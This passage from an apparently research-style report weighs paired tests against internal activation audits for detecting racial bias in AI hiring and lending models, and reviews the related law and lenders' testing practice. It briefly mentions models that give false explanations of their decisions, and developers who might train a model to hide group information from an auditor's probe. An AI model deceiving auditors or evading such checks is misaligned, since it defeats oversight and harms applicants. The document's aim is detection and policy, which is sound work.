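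*Pando* (2026) warns that internal tools can appear useful simply because they come with extra questioning of the model. To control for this, it trained models for the purpose and compared the tools with audits that had the same budget and the same record of questions and answers. When a model explained its decisions truthfully, questioning it worked at least as well as any internal method. When it gave a false explanation or none, some methods that trace which inputs affect an answer did better, but most internal methods still failed.

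Hiring models that never mention race in their explanations resemble the second case, so internal tools might help detect their biases. A fair trial would give two teams the same time and the same number of requests to find biases planted in hiring models, and would let only one team inspect activations. The other team would have to use realistic prompts and several signals of race, because outperforming a single name swap on a simple prompt would be weak evidence for internal tools.

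## Which evidence should decide deployment

A company that wants to use a model to screen applicants has to choose a base model, approve the finished system, repair any gap it finds and watch for problems after release. The evidence it needs for each decision depends largely on how much of the system is already settled.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

Approving a finished system is the simplest case. The model, prompt and cut-off score are final, so the company can run a paired test on exactly what applicants will face. It can also run past applications through the system and compare selection rates between groups, since a paired test misses most proxies. An internal audit adds little at this point, because finding that the model encodes race is not in itself a reason to reject a system that passes both checks.

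The case for internal evidence is stronger when a company is choosing a base model that it will train further. A paired test of the unadapted model measures decisions that no applicant will ever receive, and Orgad and colleagues showed that bias can return when someone retrains part of a model. But no one has yet shown that internal scores can identify which hiring or lending models will develop gaps. A safer method is to adapt each shortlisted model on a small scale, with a sample of the company's data and several draft prompts, and run paired tests on the adapted models. An internal audit could suggest conditions to include in those tests.

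To repair a known gap, a company can look inside the model for the cause, but it should also try simpler remedies, such as new instructions or a different model. Nguyen and Tan's edit made one model's hiring decisions more equal and another's less equal. Any repair therefore needs a new paired test, with files and names not used to choose the repair, and a check that the decisions are still sound.

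After release, the company should compare selection rates for each job and repeat the paired test whenever the system changes. Many employers have too few applicants to calculate useful rates alone. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, propose a way for organisations to pool their results without sharing anyone's files. Each one reports only four counts: the number of people in each of two groups (Aᵢ and Bᵢ) and the number in each who received a favourable decision (aᵢ and bᵢ). Then

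pooled gap = Σaᵢ/ΣAᵢ − Σbᵢ/ΣBᵢ

A participant working for the model's provider could invent its counts. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones were enough to make a model with a 23-point gap look fair. The researchers' defence, which collects counts over many rounds and gives less weight to auditors whose reports don't fit their earlier ones, reduced the average error by up to 78%. Pooling could still hide gaps in individual jobs, as it did at pymetrics, so employers would have to pool results only for similar jobs screened in the same way.

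### What the law requires

None of the main laws on AI in hiring and credit specifically requires a paired test or an examination of a model's internals. Where they call for measurement, they either don't specify a method or call for a comparison of outcomes between groups.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, sets the most specific requirements. An employer that relies on an automated tool for hiring or promotion must obtain an independent audit no more than a year before using the tool, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare groups' selection rates as the four-fifths rule does. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group scoring above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, though it might face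 a claim under other laws.

The EU AI Act classifies systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers must examine their data for possible biases, test the system and document how they measured potentially discriminatory effects. Lenders must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The Act doesn't require paired tests, but a provider could use them to meet some of these duties. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, so companies need to confirm which date is in force.

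Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess high-risk systems every year, but it never took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes how the state replaced it in May 2026 with a law about notice and explanation. From 1 January 2027, companies must tell people when an automated tool will materially influence a decision about a job, a loan or certain other opportunities. If the outcome is unfavourable, they must explain the tool's role and offer a human review. Existing state anti-discrimination law still applies, but the new law drops the separate duty to prevent discrimination.

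Levi and Ghaemmaghami note in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* that the start date depends on the attorney general finishing the detailed rules. They also report that companies must keep records for three years, including which version of the tool they used. An investigator could use those records to identify the version behind a disputed decision and run a paired test on it, if the vendor still has it. Connecticut has a narrower duty. Since October, employers there have had to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

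Courts may also hold vendors liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley filed *Mobley v. Workday* in 2023. He alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). The judge also questioned Workday's argument that California's civil rights laws don't apply (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

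The refusal lets the case continue without deciding whether the software discriminates, and it creates no duty to test. But employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that employers remain responsible for the outcome even when courts allow claims against vendors. An employer therefore has reason to run its own tests instead of relying on the vendor's.

### The federal retreat

Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* traces the federal retreat from disparate-impact law to an April 2025 executive order. A month later, the EEOC dropped its pending disparate-impact cases. In June 2026 it adopted an enforcement plan that prioritizes disparate treatment.

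The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion written for the EEOC, supplied a legal argument for this policy. It concludes that disparate-impact liability should cover only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer would have to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The main concern in the opinion is that employers who fear liability for unequal outcomes will make race-based decisions to avoid it.

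Burrows replies that the law forbids only unjustified disparities, and gives the example of a trucking company that rejected women because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and the EEOC obtained relief for the women in 2021.

The opinion binds only the EEOC and does not change the statute. As Epstein Becker Green points out, workers can still bring disparate-impact claims, and many states recognise such claims under their own laws. New York and New Jersey expanded theirs in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, some state laws may still require employers to collect data on race and sex, which employers would also need in order to monitor selection rates.

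At least two lawsuits challenge the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's removal of disparate impact from its fair-lending rule. The plaintiffs in one include a company that provides statistical analysis to financial institutions and a company that develops software (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026). Two non-profit groups filed the other on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

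Greenberg Traurig writes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's interpretation. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) note in *The Fair Lending Model* that courts have so far consistently read the underlying statute as prohibiting disparate impact. A lender that stopped measuring outcomes because of the new rule would take a considerable risk.

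The federal shift makes paired tests more relevant. Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, prohibits treating people differently "because of" race or sex. The Office of Legal Counsel interprets "because of" to mean that the decision would have been different without the trait. A paired test comes close to measuring that. The same rule protects every group, so an employer can't dismiss gaps that favour Black and female candidates, which many recent audits found.

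### How lenders test their models

US lenders have probably tested algorithms for discrimination for longer than anyone else. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how lenders test. The sample did not include smaller institutions or state regulators, and the interviews took place before the Bureau finalised its new rule.

Lenders commonly begin by rating each model's risk. A model that approves loans or sets prices gets a deeper review than one with less effect on customers. Reviewers then ask whether each of the model's inputs has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, and they measure how strongly it correlates with a protected trait. Some institutions keep green, yellow and red lists of inputs and ban the red ones.

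For the riskiest models, lenders also compare outcomes between groups. One common measure is the ratio of their approval rates. Another is the standardised mean difference, which divides the gap between the groups' average scores by the standard deviation of the scores. Outside mortgages, lenders generally don't have applicants' stated race, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses.

If a disparity is too large, the lender looks for another model that performs about as well with less disparity. Most interviewees said their firms search mainly by removing one input at a time and retraining the model. A few firms build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the original.

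The performance loss a lender will accept can decide which model it deploys. One interviewee described a model that scores 0.50 on a measure of how well it separates borrowers who default from those who don't, with alternatives at 0.49, 0.48 and 0.40. Some modellers would reject all three alternatives. A lender that allowed a 2% loss could accept the 0.49 model, and one that allowed 5% could also accept the 0.48 model. The interviewee asked why lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, but refuse a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

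The process that Black and colleagues describe includes neither paired tests nor internal probes. That makes sense for a conventional credit model, which receives no name to swap, only a list of numbers that reviewers can inspect in full. A language model that reads a whole application has no such list, so paired tests of names and suspected proxies would have to replace much of the input review. The risk ratings, outcome comparisons and search for a fairer alternative would still apply.

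Interviewees said that regulators' examinations drove this work more than lawsuits did. Bank examiners can inspect a lender's practices even if nobody has complained, whereas the EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints. But many lenders weakened their programmes by hiding racial data and test results from model builders, for fear that using race in development would count as disparate treatment. Model builders could therefore know that a model needed changing but not what was wrong with it. The business side could also overrule the fair-lending team and accept the legal risk.

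### A worked example

A test result should change a company's estimate of the risk according to how much more likely that result is when a gap exists:

odds of a gap after the test = odds before × (chance of this result with a gap / chance of this result without one)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 10% of the systems companies plan to deploy have a material gap, meaning one large enough to block approval. An internal audit flags 90% of those systems, but also 80% of the systems without a material gap, because most models represent race in some form. A paired test fails 70% of the systems with a gap and 5% of those without one. Out of 1,000 systems, the results would be:

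| Result | Systems with a gap | Systems without a gap | Chance of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Internal audit flags the system | 90 | 720 | 11% |
| Internal audit is clean | 10 | 180 | 5% |
| Paired test failed | 70 | 45 | 61% |
| Paired test passed | 30 | 855 | 3% |

A flag from the internal audit barely changes the estimated probability of a gap, because it is only 1.125 times as likely when a gap exists as when there is none. The audit has high sensitivity, but it flags almost everything. A failed paired test changes the estimate much more, because it is 14 times as likely when a gap exists.

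A more specific causal audit would be better evidence if its changes to the model's internal representations were no larger than those a real name causes, and its control changes were the same size. Suppose it flags 60% of the systems with a gap and 10% of those without one. If 10% of all systems have a gap, a flag would raise the chance that a system has one from 10% to 40%.

Internal audits are most valuable for finding gaps that paired tests miss. In the example, 30 of the 885 systems that pass the paired test have a gap. If each audit's errors are independent of the paired test's, the cruder audit flags 711 of these systems, including 27 with a gap, and the causal audit flags about 104, including 18 with a gap. Investigators would examine about 26 flagged systems for each gap found with the cruder audit and about six with the causal one.

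Assuming that the two tests are independent is optimistic. If both use the same unrealistic prompt, both may miss a gap that appears only when the prompt includes the company's details. These figures would then overstate the benefit of the second test.

Improving the paired test might reduce the chance of missing a gap more than adding an internal audit would. If larger samples and more realistic prompts raised the paired test's sensitivity from 70% to 95%, a model that passed would have a 0.6% chance of having a gap. A model that passed both the original paired test and the cruder audit would have a 1.7% chance.

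The chance that a system has a material gap after passing a test also depends on the starting estimate of how common such gaps are. If half of all systems had one, a system that passed the original paired test would still have a 24% chance of having one. The true error rates are unknown, but researchers could estimate them by testing systems with deliberately planted gaps.

### What to do with each combination

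The percentages in this table come from the example with the cruder internal audit. A model should pass the paired test only if the test shows that the gap is small, so an inconclusive test needs more pairs before anyone uses the table.

| Paired test | Internal audit | Chance of a gap | Defensible action | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Clean | 2% | Deploy, and monitor outcomes | Proxies may still produce unequal outcomes among real applicants |
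| Passed | Flagged | 4% | Run paired tests under the conditions the flag suggests. If the system passes, deploy it with controls on changes | A later change could bring out the bias, and applicants would bear the harm |
| Failed | Flagged | 64% | Hold the system, repair it and retest it on new files | The process it would replace may be more biased |
| Failed | Clean | 44% | Hold the system and repeat the paired test on new files | The failure may be a false alarm, and holding a fair system has costs |

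Most systems in the example pass the paired test but get an internal flag, as Gemma did in the mortgage study. Rejecting them all would block 684 acceptable systems to stop 27 with a gap. Ignoring every flag would also be a mistake, because a flag may point to a condition that nobody has tested. Whether to investigate depends on the cost of a further test and the harm it could prevent. If an investigation costs $10,000 and finding a gap would prevent harm valued at $200,000, it is worthwhile once the chance of a gap exceeds 5%. At those values, a company should investigate a flag from the causal audit, which leaves a 17% chance of a gap, but not one from the cruder audit. But a company that counts only its own legal costs will undervalue the harm.

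Fewer systems, 16 in 1,000, fail the paired test but pass the internal audit. If the auditor repeats the paired test and the repeat's errors are independent of the first test's, a second failure raises the chance of a gap from 44% to 92%, and a pass lowers it to 20%. The auditor must also check the test's design, because a repeat with the same mistake, such as giving weaker profiles to one group, would produce the same false alarm.

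Employers in the experiment by Kline and colleagues contacted Black applicants less often than White ones, so a model with a small gap could be an improvement on human screeners. A company that uses this argument against holding back a biased model should measure its present process too. Even if the model is fairer, its unequal treatment may still be unlawful.

### Whether regulators should require both levels

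Tripathy and Buckmann want companies to be required to test models' internals as well as their outputs. The experience of lenders supports a requirement, because it suggests that companies may do little voluntarily. One interviewee told Black and colleagues that insurers were "not gonna do it otherwise". Another said that testing without a legal mandate could increase a firm's legal risk. A company that tests only outputs may also miss a bias that appears after someone rewrites the prompt.

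The cost of running the model is a weak objection, because responses are cheap and an internal audit of a small open model needs no commercial service. The larger expense is the staff time needed to prepare the files, analyse the activations and follow up flags. In the worked example, the cruder internal audit alone would lead to 810 investigations and find 90 gaps, or nine investigations per gap. The paired test would lead to 115 investigations and find 70 gaps, or fewer than two investigations per gap. If regulators required companies to follow up every internal flag, most of the work would be on systems without a material gap, and companies might start treating the follow-up as a formality.

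Internal audits are harder to require when a model's weights are closed. Biswas and colleagues treat the model's answers as the only trustworthy evidence because outside auditors can't verify what a provider discloses about its own system. If a regulator required an internal audit for every deployment, an employer using a closed model would have to rely on the provider's own test or switch to an open model, which might do the job worse.

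Regulators could send examiners to inspect closed models in confidence, as they do at banks. But US fair-lending supervision covers companies that lend directly to consumers, not companies such as credit-score vendors, so regulators would probably need new powers over model developers. Confidential inspections also make it difficult for outsiders to judge whether the tests work, and they depend on the regulator's priorities. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a memo that largely ended its reviews for disparate impact before it changed the rule itself.

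A compulsory internal score would also give developers a reason to train a model to hide group information from the auditor's probe, which they could do without making its decisions any fairer. Changing the probe regularly would make this harder, but scores from different years would then be difficult to compare.

A narrower requirement would avoid most of these problems. Regulators could require realistic paired tests and outcome monitoring for every system that makes consequential decisions about people. They could require internal audits only when a developer releases a model that many companies will adapt, or when a company can't find the cause of a failed paired test. In the first case, the developer already has the weights, and one audit could inform many later tests. Regulators could extend the audit requirement if causal audits predicted gaps in blind trials with an acceptable rate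 of false alarms.

Under this approach, some systems would carry a bias that no one discovers until a change brings it out. Requiring a retest after every change would reduce that risk, provided that companies control who can edit the prompt and record each version.
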